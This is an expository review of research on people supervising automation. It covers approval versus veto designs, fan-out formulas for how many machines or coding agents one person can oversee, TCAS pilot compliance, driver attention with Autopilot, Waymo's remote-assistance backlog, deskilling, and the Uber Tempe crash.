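Nine of the ten pilots who saw the bad route at the start explored other kinds of route, more than in either of the other groups. The usual explanation, that people stop searching once they see the machine's answer, therefore doesn't fit this case either. Several of these pilots treated the computer's proposal as the default. They worked out a better route to the west, rejected it because part of it had moderate turbulence, and went back to the proposal without examining its weaknesses as closely.

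Working without a proposal also had drawbacks. In a case where the wind made a northern detour better, four of the ten sketchers went south, compared with one of the other 20 pilots. The southern detour used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. In the case with the bad recommendation, one sketcher chose a detour that used 24% more fuel than the sensible route.

### Deciding when to veto

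Someone with a veto has to work out whether there is anything to decide, whereas an approver knows because the machine has stopped for a decision. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem in a proposed air traffic control system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only for exceptions. They taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers its rules and had them resolve invented incidents together, such as communication failures and a loss of cabin pressure.

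Controllers who intervened early had little evidence to justify taking control back from the pilots and added to their workload, but if they waited for better evidence, they had to take over when the situation was already getting worse. An alarm with a fixed threshold doesn't solve this problem, because designers typically set the threshold so that the alarm goes off too early or too late.

Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, when the process departs from what people expect, from an exception, when whoever is handling the anomaly isn't coping. Two aircraft on converging paths are an anomaly, but a controller needs to intervene only if the pilots won't resolve the conflict. A sensor can measure the distance between the aircraft much more easily than it can judge whether the pilots will do so. Similarly, supervisors of automated steel plants in the 1970s didn't know how their own actions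 would interact with the automatic corrections already under way, so they often left faults to get worse.

These studies used incidents written to be difficult, and they describe how controllers reasoned, not how often a veto fails. They do show why a veto window long enough for a quick reaction may still be too short. The controller waits to find out whether a veto would be right before pressing the button.

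### Who should start a handover

The same choice arises when a person and a machine pass a task back and forth. *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* (Montgomery, 2001) reports a study for NASA's Langley Research Center in which 17 students controlled the water levels in two simulated reservoirs while watching four gauges and responding to a coloured signal. A computer could take over the gauges. In some versions, the student decided when to hand them over and when to take them back. In others, the computer took them when the student's performance slipped, and either waited for the student to take them back or returned them itself once performance recovered.

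Students who made every switch themselves reset 86% of the gauges that went out of range. That figure rose to between 93% and 95% when the computer started the switches based on students' performance across all their tasks, largely because the computer then controlled the gauges for longer. But students also lost track of who was in control more often, pressing gauge buttons while the computer had the gauges in 1.4% of display updates when they made every switch themselves, 6.1% when the computer only took the gauges, and 9.4% when it switched in both directions.

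A second experiment, with 18 students, added a form of approval. The computer sounded a tone when it was time to switch in either direction, and the student made the switch. If the student ignored the tone, a label on the screen changed from white to blue and eventually red. With this design, switching in both directions no longer caused more confusion than letting the computer take the gauges by itself. The students reset about 90% of the gauges, compared with 95% when the computer took over without asking.

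Montgomery suggests that switching by hand helped students remember which mode they were in. This explanation is plausible, although the comparison is between two experiments with different students. It fits the finding that students who carried out an aid's advice by hand could later manage without it.

### Where approval works, and attempts to improve it

Approval has the clearest advantage when requests are few, waiting does little harm, and the person can tell from the proposal what will happen. A handover request meets all three conditions. The firing decisions in the drone experiment did not meet the second, because a target was lost if nobody attended to it in time. The pilots' instructions did not meet the third, because the wording did not reveal what the automation would do.

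When there are too many requests, requiring approval can stop fewer bad actions than a veto. Suppose an approver rushes through every draft and stops 30% of the bad ones, while a supervisor with a veto looks at only 70% of drafts but stops 80% of the bad ones among them. The supervisor stops 56% of all bad drafts. These figures are invented, but in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, people with a veto did spend more time checking.

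Telling people to check has not worked well. In a second experiment, Skitka tested 144 students, 48 of them alone and the rest in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Some learned in training that they must verify each instruction, and others learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Neither the label nor the order to verify had a measurable effect. Students who learned about the bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as everyone else.

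Adding a second person made no measurable difference either. Students in this experiment missed about 31% of the unannounced events, so a pair would have missed only about 10% if its members had missed events independently. But they were not independent checks on each other, because both had the same aid and the co-pilot also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers made airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, which also had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may only mean that careful pilots feel responsible. Some pilots later falsely remembered seeing signals that confirmed what the automation had told them. Approvers who are asked whether they checked may therefore sincerely but wrongly say yes.

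Changing what people see is more promising, because Olson and Sarter traced many missed conflicts to poor feedback. A system could show what will happen after approval, such as the resulting flight path, instead of only the command. But in the drone experiment, people with the timeline had more attention to spare than people with the table, yet scored no better. Many watched the timeline so closely that they stopped looking at the map and flew drones through marked threat areas.

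A preview is also only as accurate as the machine's predictions. The flight-planning computer recommended the route between the two storms because the forecast showed no rain or turbulence there. A preview based on that forecast would have made the route look safe. The pilots needed to see how far the storms might move if the forecast was wrong.

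## How many machines one person can supervise

Someone who approves or vetoes a machine's actions often supervises more than one machine. A remote assistant may help several driverless cars, and a developer may run three coding agents. The number of machines one person can keep working at once, called the fan-out, depends on how long each machine can be left alone and how much attention it then needs.

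### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then takes to get it working well again. Each machine therefore takes up this fraction of the person's time:

IT / (NT + IT)

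The person can add machines until these fractions add up to one, which gives

Fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1.

Put another way, while one machine runs, the person has time to serve NT/IT others.

Suppose a coding agent needs 60 seconds of attention each time it stops. If it runs for 45 seconds between stops, the fan-out is 45/60 + 1 = 1.75, so one person can't quite keep two agents running. Even working without a break, the person would leave each agent waiting for 15 seconds in every two minutes. If the agent runs for 45 minutes between stops, the fan-out is 2,700/60 + 1 = 46.

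The formula counts a machine as working while the person attends to it. That makes sense for a robot that keeps moving while someone steers it, but an agent that has stopped for approval does nothing while the person reads. On average, only 0.75 of the 1.75 agents is running at any moment, so together they do less work than one agent running without review.

Olsen and Goodrich warn against increasing neglect time for its own sake. A robot that moves at half speed takes twice as long to reach the point where it needs help, so fan-out rises even though the robot gets less done.

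They divide an interaction into four parts: choosing which machine to help, understanding its situation, deciding what it should do, and giving it the instruction. They expected the second part to limit fan-out the most, and to take longer as the number of machines grows. If they are right, the formula overestimates fan-out when there are many machines, because it assumes that the fortieth machine takes no longer to understand than the second.

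### Waiting for attention

The formula also assumes that machines need help one at a time. In practice, several may stop at once, and at other times none do. Suppose agents run for an average of five minutes between stops and need an average of one minute's attention at each stop, which gives a fan-out of six. If both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions, a standard queueing model gives these results.

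| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait for attention at each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 39 seconds |
| 5 | 72% | 60 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 85 seconds |
| 8 | 93% | 156 seconds |

With six agents, the person is idle almost a fifth of the time, yet each agent waits nearly a minute and a half whenever it stops.

This model assumes that the person notices every stop at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time (WT) that also covers stops the person hasn't noticed:

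Fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If each of the five-minute agents waits two minutes before anyone notices that it has stopped, the fan-out falls from 6 to 2.7, even if no queue forms.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the formula with data from the four-drone experiment that compared a veto with firing by hand. Waits that the operator hadn't noticed averaged 264 seconds, while queues averaged 35 seconds and solving a problem took operators an average of 82 seconds. In the busier session, including the waits in the formula lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the design. The drop was smallest in the veto group, whose members still had to notice when a drone's plan needed changing.

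These percentages are rough because only three people used each design. The formula also counts the time a drone spends in a queue twice, once as that drone's waiting time and again as the operator's interaction time with another drone. Unnoticed waits aren't counted twice, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded them only when the operator was doing nothing else.

False alarms further reduce the number of machines one person can supervise. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the original fan-out formula ignores them. If half of an agent's requests for help are needless but still take a minute each, neglect time falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, and fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5.

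Cummings and Mitchell cite three studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Long queues may be part of the reason, although the waits in the table grow steadily, with no jump at 70%. Fan-out is the number of machines that would keep a person busy all the time. A designer who kept to the 70% limit would assign one person four of the five-minute agents instead of six, or about 32 of the 45-minute agents instead of 46.

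### Machines that go wrong without stopping

Even 32 is far too many if an agent can go wrong while it is still running. Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as ending when performance falls below an acceptable level. In their simplest example, a robot drives in a given direction until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits, so it stops at the moment it needs help. An AI agent may keep running after it needs help, so the time from one stop to the next may be much longer than its neglect time.

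Suppose an agent misreads its instructions ten minutes into a 45-minute run and spends the other 35 minutes on the wrong task. Its neglect time is then ten minutes, which gives a fan-out of 11 instead of 46. To catch such errors within ten minutes, the person would have to check every agent every ten minutes. At a minute per check, they could supervise only ten agents. That assumes a minute is enough to spot the error, which is doubtful because agents write much faster than people read.

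Silent errors also add up across many agents. A person supervising 46 agents deals with one run every minute, or 480 in an eight-hour day. If one run in a hundred fails silently, that person will receive about five bad results a day that look like finished work.

Olsen and Goodrich knew that a robot can seem to be making good progress, closing in on its target quickly, while driving into a dead end that it will have to back out of. In their experiments, people often noticed such problems and stepped in before the robot detected them, so Olsen and Goodrich suggested measuring neglect time from how people actually use the robot. But they found that this measure depends on trust, because people who distrust a robot intervene sooner. Conversely, people who trust a faulty agent too much should leave it alone for longer, which will raise their measured fan-out if nothing else reveals the fault.

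### Missiles, drones and robots

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that one person could handle up to 12 Tomahawk missiles that could be redirected in flight, one of the highest numbers on record. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, so the operator only had to make decisions about the mission.

In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, Cummings (2004) describes testing a simulator for the same job with 42 Navy personnel. They had to watch missiles in flight, redirect them when orders changed, and answer questions in a chat window when they had time. Workload rose and performance fell as the number of missiles and the complexity of the scenarios increased.

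Cummings had repeatedly told participants that the chat was their least important task, but many answered every message before dealing with an urgent change of target. Participants who were still answering messages ten seconds after the alert tended to score worse overall, though the correlation was modest (−0.29) and Cummings had not planned this analysis in advance. Still, an operator's capacity depends on everything that competes for attention, including messages unrelated to controlling the machines.

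In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) compared the missile study with earlier work on other vehicles. These are some of the numbers they extracted.

| Vehicles | What was left to the person | Most that one person handled |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones | Navigation and sensors | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Approving routes and running the sensors | 2 |
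| Combat drones | Approving proposed targets and routes | 4 |
| Self-coordinating munitions | High-level goals | 8 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Decisions about the mission | 12 |

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues concluded that one person can handle four or five vehicles when they must approve the computer's decisions, and eight to 12 when the computer acts unless vetoed. Their ratings of the studies only partly support this. They classed the missile study, which had the highest number, as one in which the operator still approved decisions about the mission. It differed from the other studies because the missiles needed no help with navigation. Relieving people of a whole type of work may matter more than replacing approval with a veto.

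The maximum in such a table can be just the largest number the experimenters tried. It is also a weak measure of quality, because most of the studies relied on experts to judge whether performance was acceptable. In one of the combat drone studies, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and more often attacked things that weren't targets. In another, a model that accounted for fuel, delays and missed targets predicted that one person would do best with two to four drones and significantly worse with more than about five.

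The type of supervision also makes a large difference. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people send simulated robots to search an area. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that their results levelled off at about eight robots, but found other tasks with no such plateau. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones efficiently when the only task was to monitor whether they were in working order.

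Designers still use the formula to plan new systems. *FleetScape* (2026) describes pilots who supervise a fleet of inspection drones, each of which needs attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control of a drone occupies a pilot for about 38 seconds, so if every interaction took that long, the fan-out would be about seven. *FleetScape* then tested fleets of five, 10 and 15. Only five of the 38 seconds are spent regaining awareness of the drone's situation, which Olsen and Goodrich expected to be the main limit.

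Very low workload estimates need particular care. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots practising tasks such as handling a test tube would take 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time. By the same arithmetic, one person could supervise about 118 robots on the least demanding task. But the estimate comes from measurements of one robot at a time, and the paper warns that such averages give no upper limit for how many robots might need help at the same time or how long they would wait.

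### One commander and a swarm

A person can direct many more robots by giving one command to a whole group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of a military swarm system, notes that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots if each works independently, and puts the usual limit at eight to 12. If a one-minute command goes to ten robots that can each run unattended for five minutes, the operator spends an average of six seconds on each, and the fan-out (the number of robots one person can direct) rises from six to 51.

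The US defence research agency DARPA tried this in the field in its OFFSET programme. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes how one "swarm commander" deployed and managed a team's whole swarm through a virtual-reality display. The commander assigned tactics to single vehicles or groups, and software passed the orders on. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan from a library of ready-made tactics and could test it on simulated vehicles. One person could manage the swarm partly because this planning removed many of the decisions the commander would otherwise have faced during the mission.

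Findings differ on whether larger swarms are harder to supervise. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, cites experiments in which neither workload nor the number of instructions changed significantly with swarm size, as long as people commanded the swarm as a whole. But in *From One to Many* (2024), people found the task harder when more robots were active, particularly in longer sessions. Both results could hold if watching more robots takes more effort even when they need no more commands.

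A shared command saves time only when the robots need the same instruction. If one robot in a swarm of fifty has a fault, the commander still has to find that robot and deal with it individually. Developers who run several coding agents can rarely use shared commands, because they usually give each agent a different task.

### Developers running several coding agents

Of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed, eight reported running three agents at once, the most common number. The developers' maximums ranged from three to eight, though one also described giving small, isolated problems to 20 agents in the cloud.

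All 14 developers said that running agents in parallel created extra work. Agents' errors and questions needed an immediate response, but developers missed these most often, so an agent could sit idle until someone looked. Cummings and Mitchell found the same unnoticed waiting with drones. The agents could also interfere with each other's work, which the fan-out formula doesn't allow for. One developer had spent more time reconciling overlapping changes than doing the tasks one after another would have taken.

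Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, to deal with these problems. It plans which tasks can run side by side without conflict, summarises what each agent has done, and shows on a dashboard which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. They tested it with 16 developers at their company, most of whom were fairly new to running several agents. Each developer had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs, or tickets, with the tool and 20 minutes for six others without it. Half used the tool first.

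| Average result | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed tickets 63% faster with the tool and used about one more agent at the peak. The first four differences in the table are statistically significant, but the differences in control and redirecting are not.

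The experiment may understate the gain in speed. Fourteen of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with the tool and had nothing left to do, and most of those who started with the tool applied what they had learned when they later worked without it. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the dashboard, because everyone used the planner and the summaries as well.

The results for control are harder to interpret. With 16 people, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. Both measures are developers' own ratings, and nobody checked whether their corrections put the agents back on track. But the same people reported a large improvement in noticing when an agent needed them, so any improvement in control was probably much smaller.

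The interviews afterwards suggest why. The dashboard told developers that an agent had stopped, but they still had to work out whether its approach was right and what to tell it. In terms of the formula, the tool shortened the waiting time but may have left much of the interaction time unchanged. Some developers also felt they knew less about the code with the tool, because keeping track of the agents by hand had made them review what each one was doing. One said the tool made them more inclined to keep going and less likely to inspect the work closely. Nine of the 16 saw no difference between the two setups in how easy it was to check the agents' output.

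Long and colleagues did not require anyone to review the code. Developers with the tool completed a ticket about every 2.2 minutes, compared with 3.7 minutes without it. If each ticket had also needed five minutes of review by the same person, the times would have been 7.2 and 8.7 minutes, and the 63% gain in speed would have shrunk to about 20%.

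## Records of pilots, drivers and remote operators at work

People at work wait much longer for a failure than participants in experiments, who usually meet one within hours and know that one is likely. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, counted 1,256 initial commands to avoid another aircraft in about nine million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe. At that rate, a pilot who flies 600 hours a year would receive one about every 12 years.

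Field records cover people who have supervised the same kind of machine for years, with lives at stake, but they lack the random assignment that lets an experiment show causes. They also omit anything that no instrument measured and nobody reported. Radar can show that an aircraft failed to climb on command, but not whether the pilot missed the command or had a good reason to ignore it.

### Five seconds to climb or descend

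Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It tracks nearby aircraft and, if one is on course for a collision, gives the pilot a command to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate their commands so that the aircraft don't both climb or both descend. The pilot has one of the simplest supervisory jobs, which is only to notice the command, accept it and fly it.

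The designers assumed that a pilot would begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and accelerate at a quarter of the force of gravity. After a climb command, the aircraft should reach 1,500 feet a minute. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, checked these assumptions against eight months of radar data from around Boston. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, used a much larger set of 80,955 American encounters from 2008 to 2016. The table compares responses to climb commands in these two studies and the European one.

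| Record | What counted as following a climb command | Share that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kuchar and Drumm | Starting within 5 seconds and reaching 1,500 feet a minute | 13% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, strict method | Climbing at about the required rate after 8 seconds | 22% |
| Michalski and Drozdowski, lenient method | Climbing as fast as a pilot could by then, after a 5-second delay | 30% |
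| Londner and Moss | Climbing at 400 feet a minute or more within 15 seconds | 44% |

Pilots fell well short of the designers' assumption by every measure, but differences in definition explain much of the variation in the results. An aircraft descending at 1,000 feet a minute needs about five seconds of acceleration to reach the required climb, so even a pilot who responded on time, after five seconds, would fail a strict test at eight seconds.

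The strict method also counts late responses as wrong. Across all types of command, it classed 34% of European responses as opposite to the instruction after eight seconds. The share was 17% among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds and 11% among those that lasted at least 16. Over the same period, the share of correct responses rose from 38% to 58%. Many of the aircraft whose responses were classed as opposite had been climbing or descending fast towards their assigned altitude, and their pilots had not levelled off yet.

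Responses to climb commands didn't improve in this way. Pilots had followed 22% of them after eight seconds and 14% of those still active after 16 seconds. This comparison probably understates how well pilots responded, because a command ends when the danger has passed. Pilots who climb promptly may end the command early and so drop out of the later figures.

Some pilots were right not to comply. US crews may disregard a command if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they can stay clear of it. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of US commands came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. When a command would have reversed the path of an aircraft approaching one of two parallel runways, pilots responded only 7% of the time. Nearly all of these commands were to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing.

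Good visibility can't explain everything. Pilots are less likely to see the other aircraft at high altitude, where closing speeds are greater. Yet above about 29,000 feet, European pilots were following only four of 28 climb commands after eight seconds. In most of the other cases, they responded too weakly or not at all.

An average compliance rate can also hide which situations are most dangerous. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters, first giving every pilot who received a climb or descend command the same chance of responding, and then varying that chance with the circumstances. The second version produced more near-collisions because pilots were less likely to respond when responding would have helped most. For example, they obeyed about 71% of commands that did not reverse their current climb or descent, but 29% of those that did. A safety analyst who knows only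 that supervisors respond to 60% of alarms could therefore underestimate the risk.

Partial compliance still helps, and Kuchar and Drumm consider TCAS an extremely successful last resort. In the closest European encounters, the four aircraft whose pilots followed a descend command passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft. The two whose pilots did the opposite passed within 60 feet on average. With so few cases, these averages only illustrate the danger.

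### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American fighter jets compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and begins a recovery at the last instant, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. The pilot can override it but doesn't have to do anything for it to work. Much like the system Inagaki described, it acts only after the pilot has failed to.

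Auto-GCAS pulled up 1,670 times without a failure in tests that ended in 2010, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. That is a strong result, although it is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software, and the Air Force had confirmed four saves. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports the fourth, which no warning or veto window could have achieved because the pilot was unconscious. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, later counted ten pilots and nine F-16s saved, according to Defence Blog.

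A count of saves doesn't show how often the system succeeds, because it leaves out needless pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. Some of the conscious pilots might also have recovered without help. The newer F-35A had no saves when Asia Times reported on it, about a year after the Air Force began installing the system. Such emergencies are rare, so the lack of saves is weak evidence about whether the system works.

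The case for letting automation fly the aircraft is weaker for TCAS than for terrain avoidance. A mountain doesn't move, and pulling up is nearly always the right response to one, whereas TCAS has to predict another aircraft's path. Kuchar and Drumm point out that TCAS also can't detect bad weather, terrain or air traffic controllers' instructions, and they call this a major reason why it only gives advice. Like any warning, that advice also has to come early, when the other aircraft may still turn out to be no threat.

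### Why Tesla drivers look both watchful and distracted

The records of car drivers seem to contradict one another. Some come from naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors record people's ordinary driving for days to years. Earlier studies concentrated on crashes and near-crashes. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) describes a project that also aimed to record the unusual but harmless moments in which people and automation share the driving.

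Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT (2019) examined thousands of handovers from Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and found that drivers remained "functionally vigilant", meaning that they still dealt with difficult situations in time. But Alberto Morando and colleagues (2021) found that Tesla drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time with Autopilot on than when driving by hand. In a four-week field trial, Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) saw signs of disengagement increase as drivers got used to a car that kept itself in its lane.

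Both findings can be correct, because Fridman and colleagues looked at whether drivers coped, while the glance studies looked at where their attention went. Drivers choose when to look away, and if they mostly do so on an empty, straight road, their average attention can fall a good deal without affecting many handovers. Choosing when to look away protects them only from trouble they can see coming, not from a car that suddenly steers the wrong way on an easy stretch.

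A collection of handovers is also biased in drivers' favour, because it includes only cases in which the driver took control. A driver who misses a hazard without consequence may leave no handover in the data. Serious failures may be too rare to appear. Even 3,000 handovers without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of one in 1,000. If 100,000 drivers each had one difficult handover a day, that rate would produce 100 failures daily.

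Glance records have the opposite weakness, since most long glances away from the road end harmlessly. Looking at the road doesn't guarantee a response either, since the test-track drivers watched an obstacle and still hit it. The glance studies are good evidence that drivers reduce their margin of safety when the car is driving. Fridman and colleagues' result suggests that the remaining margin is usually enough, but it can't establish how often the margin is too small.

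### When many driverless cars ask at once

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over. Under remote assistance, the car's software sends a question to a person in an operations centre when it is unsure. The person gives advice, but the software keeps control of the driving. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes the "fleet response" agents who do this for Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis.

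On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They sent so many requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo eventually paused the service and instructed its cars to pull over.

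A rough calculation shows how suddenly such a system can fail. The figures are invented, because Waymo's account gives neither the number of agents on duty nor their response times. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask a question every two hours on average, and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. Eight agents would be busy about half the time, and if the questions came at random, the average wait would be about half a second. If a power cut then tripled the rate of questions, the cars would ask up to 1,500 an hour, but eight agents can answer only 960. After half an hour, about 190 cars would be waiting, and a new question would wait about 12 minutes for an agent.

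Sharing a pool of remote agents works well only while the cars need help at different times. A power cut affects all the cars at once, and stopped cars can create more work by blocking one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, agents may have to free particular cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

Stopping to request help is usually a safe default, but a stopped car can block emergency vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services during the power cut, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, so the people best placed to report a blocked street had trouble getting through.

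Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Waymo's main remedy is nevertheless a software change that gives the cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. Fewer requests for confirmation will shorten the queue without extra staff. Whether the change also makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents used to overrule them, which Waymo does not report. If agents nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do, the checks achieved little.

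### Whether supervisors lose their skills

Testing Bainbridge's warning that skills fade without use requires people who have worked with automation for years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Although the test took place in a simulator, the pilots had long used automation on real flights.

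When flying by hand, the pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls reasonably well, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

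Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what in time. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although correct altimeters were available in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off, and half of them set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar failures.

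This partly supports Bainbridge. Her example of lost skill was an operator who overshoots when adjusting a process by hand, but the pilots' manual flying skills had held up better than their ability to keep track of the flight. An experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) found the same difference in pilots who stopped flying altogether for four months. That experiment strengthens the evidence for this difference, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for their pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation.

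Supervisors may lose less of their skill to automation if they keep following the work. The experimenters asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, although with only 16 pilots the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had stopped following the flight when the computer did the navigating and so lost the skill. This is reasonable, but pilots who find navigation difficult might also be more inclined to let their minds wander.

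Medicine allows a more direct comparison of people before and after they use automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. The doctor still does the examination, so this is not full supervisory control, but the comparison can show whether people get worse at a task after a machine has helped them with it.

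Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in a *Lancet* journal, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, summarises the results. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The drop is large enough to matter to patients. But the doctors did not choose at random which patients to examine without AI, and the two periods may have differed in other ways, such as the season or the mix of patients.

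A later Norwegian trial did not find such a loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
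|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group of doctors did significantly worse after losing the AI than before they had it. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement, but almost none of it remained once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found the fewest growths before AI did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The less experienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

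The Norwegian result weakens the Polish one without refuting it. Given the statistical uncertainty, the Norwegian data for experienced doctors are consistent with a fall from about 28% to 23%, and the Polish data with a fall as small as 1.6 percentage points, so a real loss of two to five points would fit both. The studies also counted different things. A doctor who began to overlook only very small growths would show a decline in the Polish figures but not in the Norwegian ones.

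Doctors who train with AI from the start have less skill to lose, and the aid might help them build it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had used AI during their training got better results in later examinations. The study compared only six doctors and relied on existing records, so differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

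## Accidents in which the automation acted before anyone could stop it

Accident investigators often have a second-by-second record of what a machine and its supervisor did, so they can work out whether the supervisor failed to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do or act in time. One accident shows that people can fail in a particular way, but not how often they do, because hardly anyone investigates the flights and trading days on which a supervisor put things right. Investigators also know how each case ended, which can make the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time.

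### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one supervisor in the driver's seat. This timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

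| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The supervisor looks down to where she has put her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classes her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
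| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The supervisor looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software starts to slow the car gently |
| 0.02 | The supervisor turns the wheel |

The supervisor failed at the first stage, noticing the danger. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. When she looked up, even instant full braking would probably not have stopped the car in time, though it would have slowed it a great deal.

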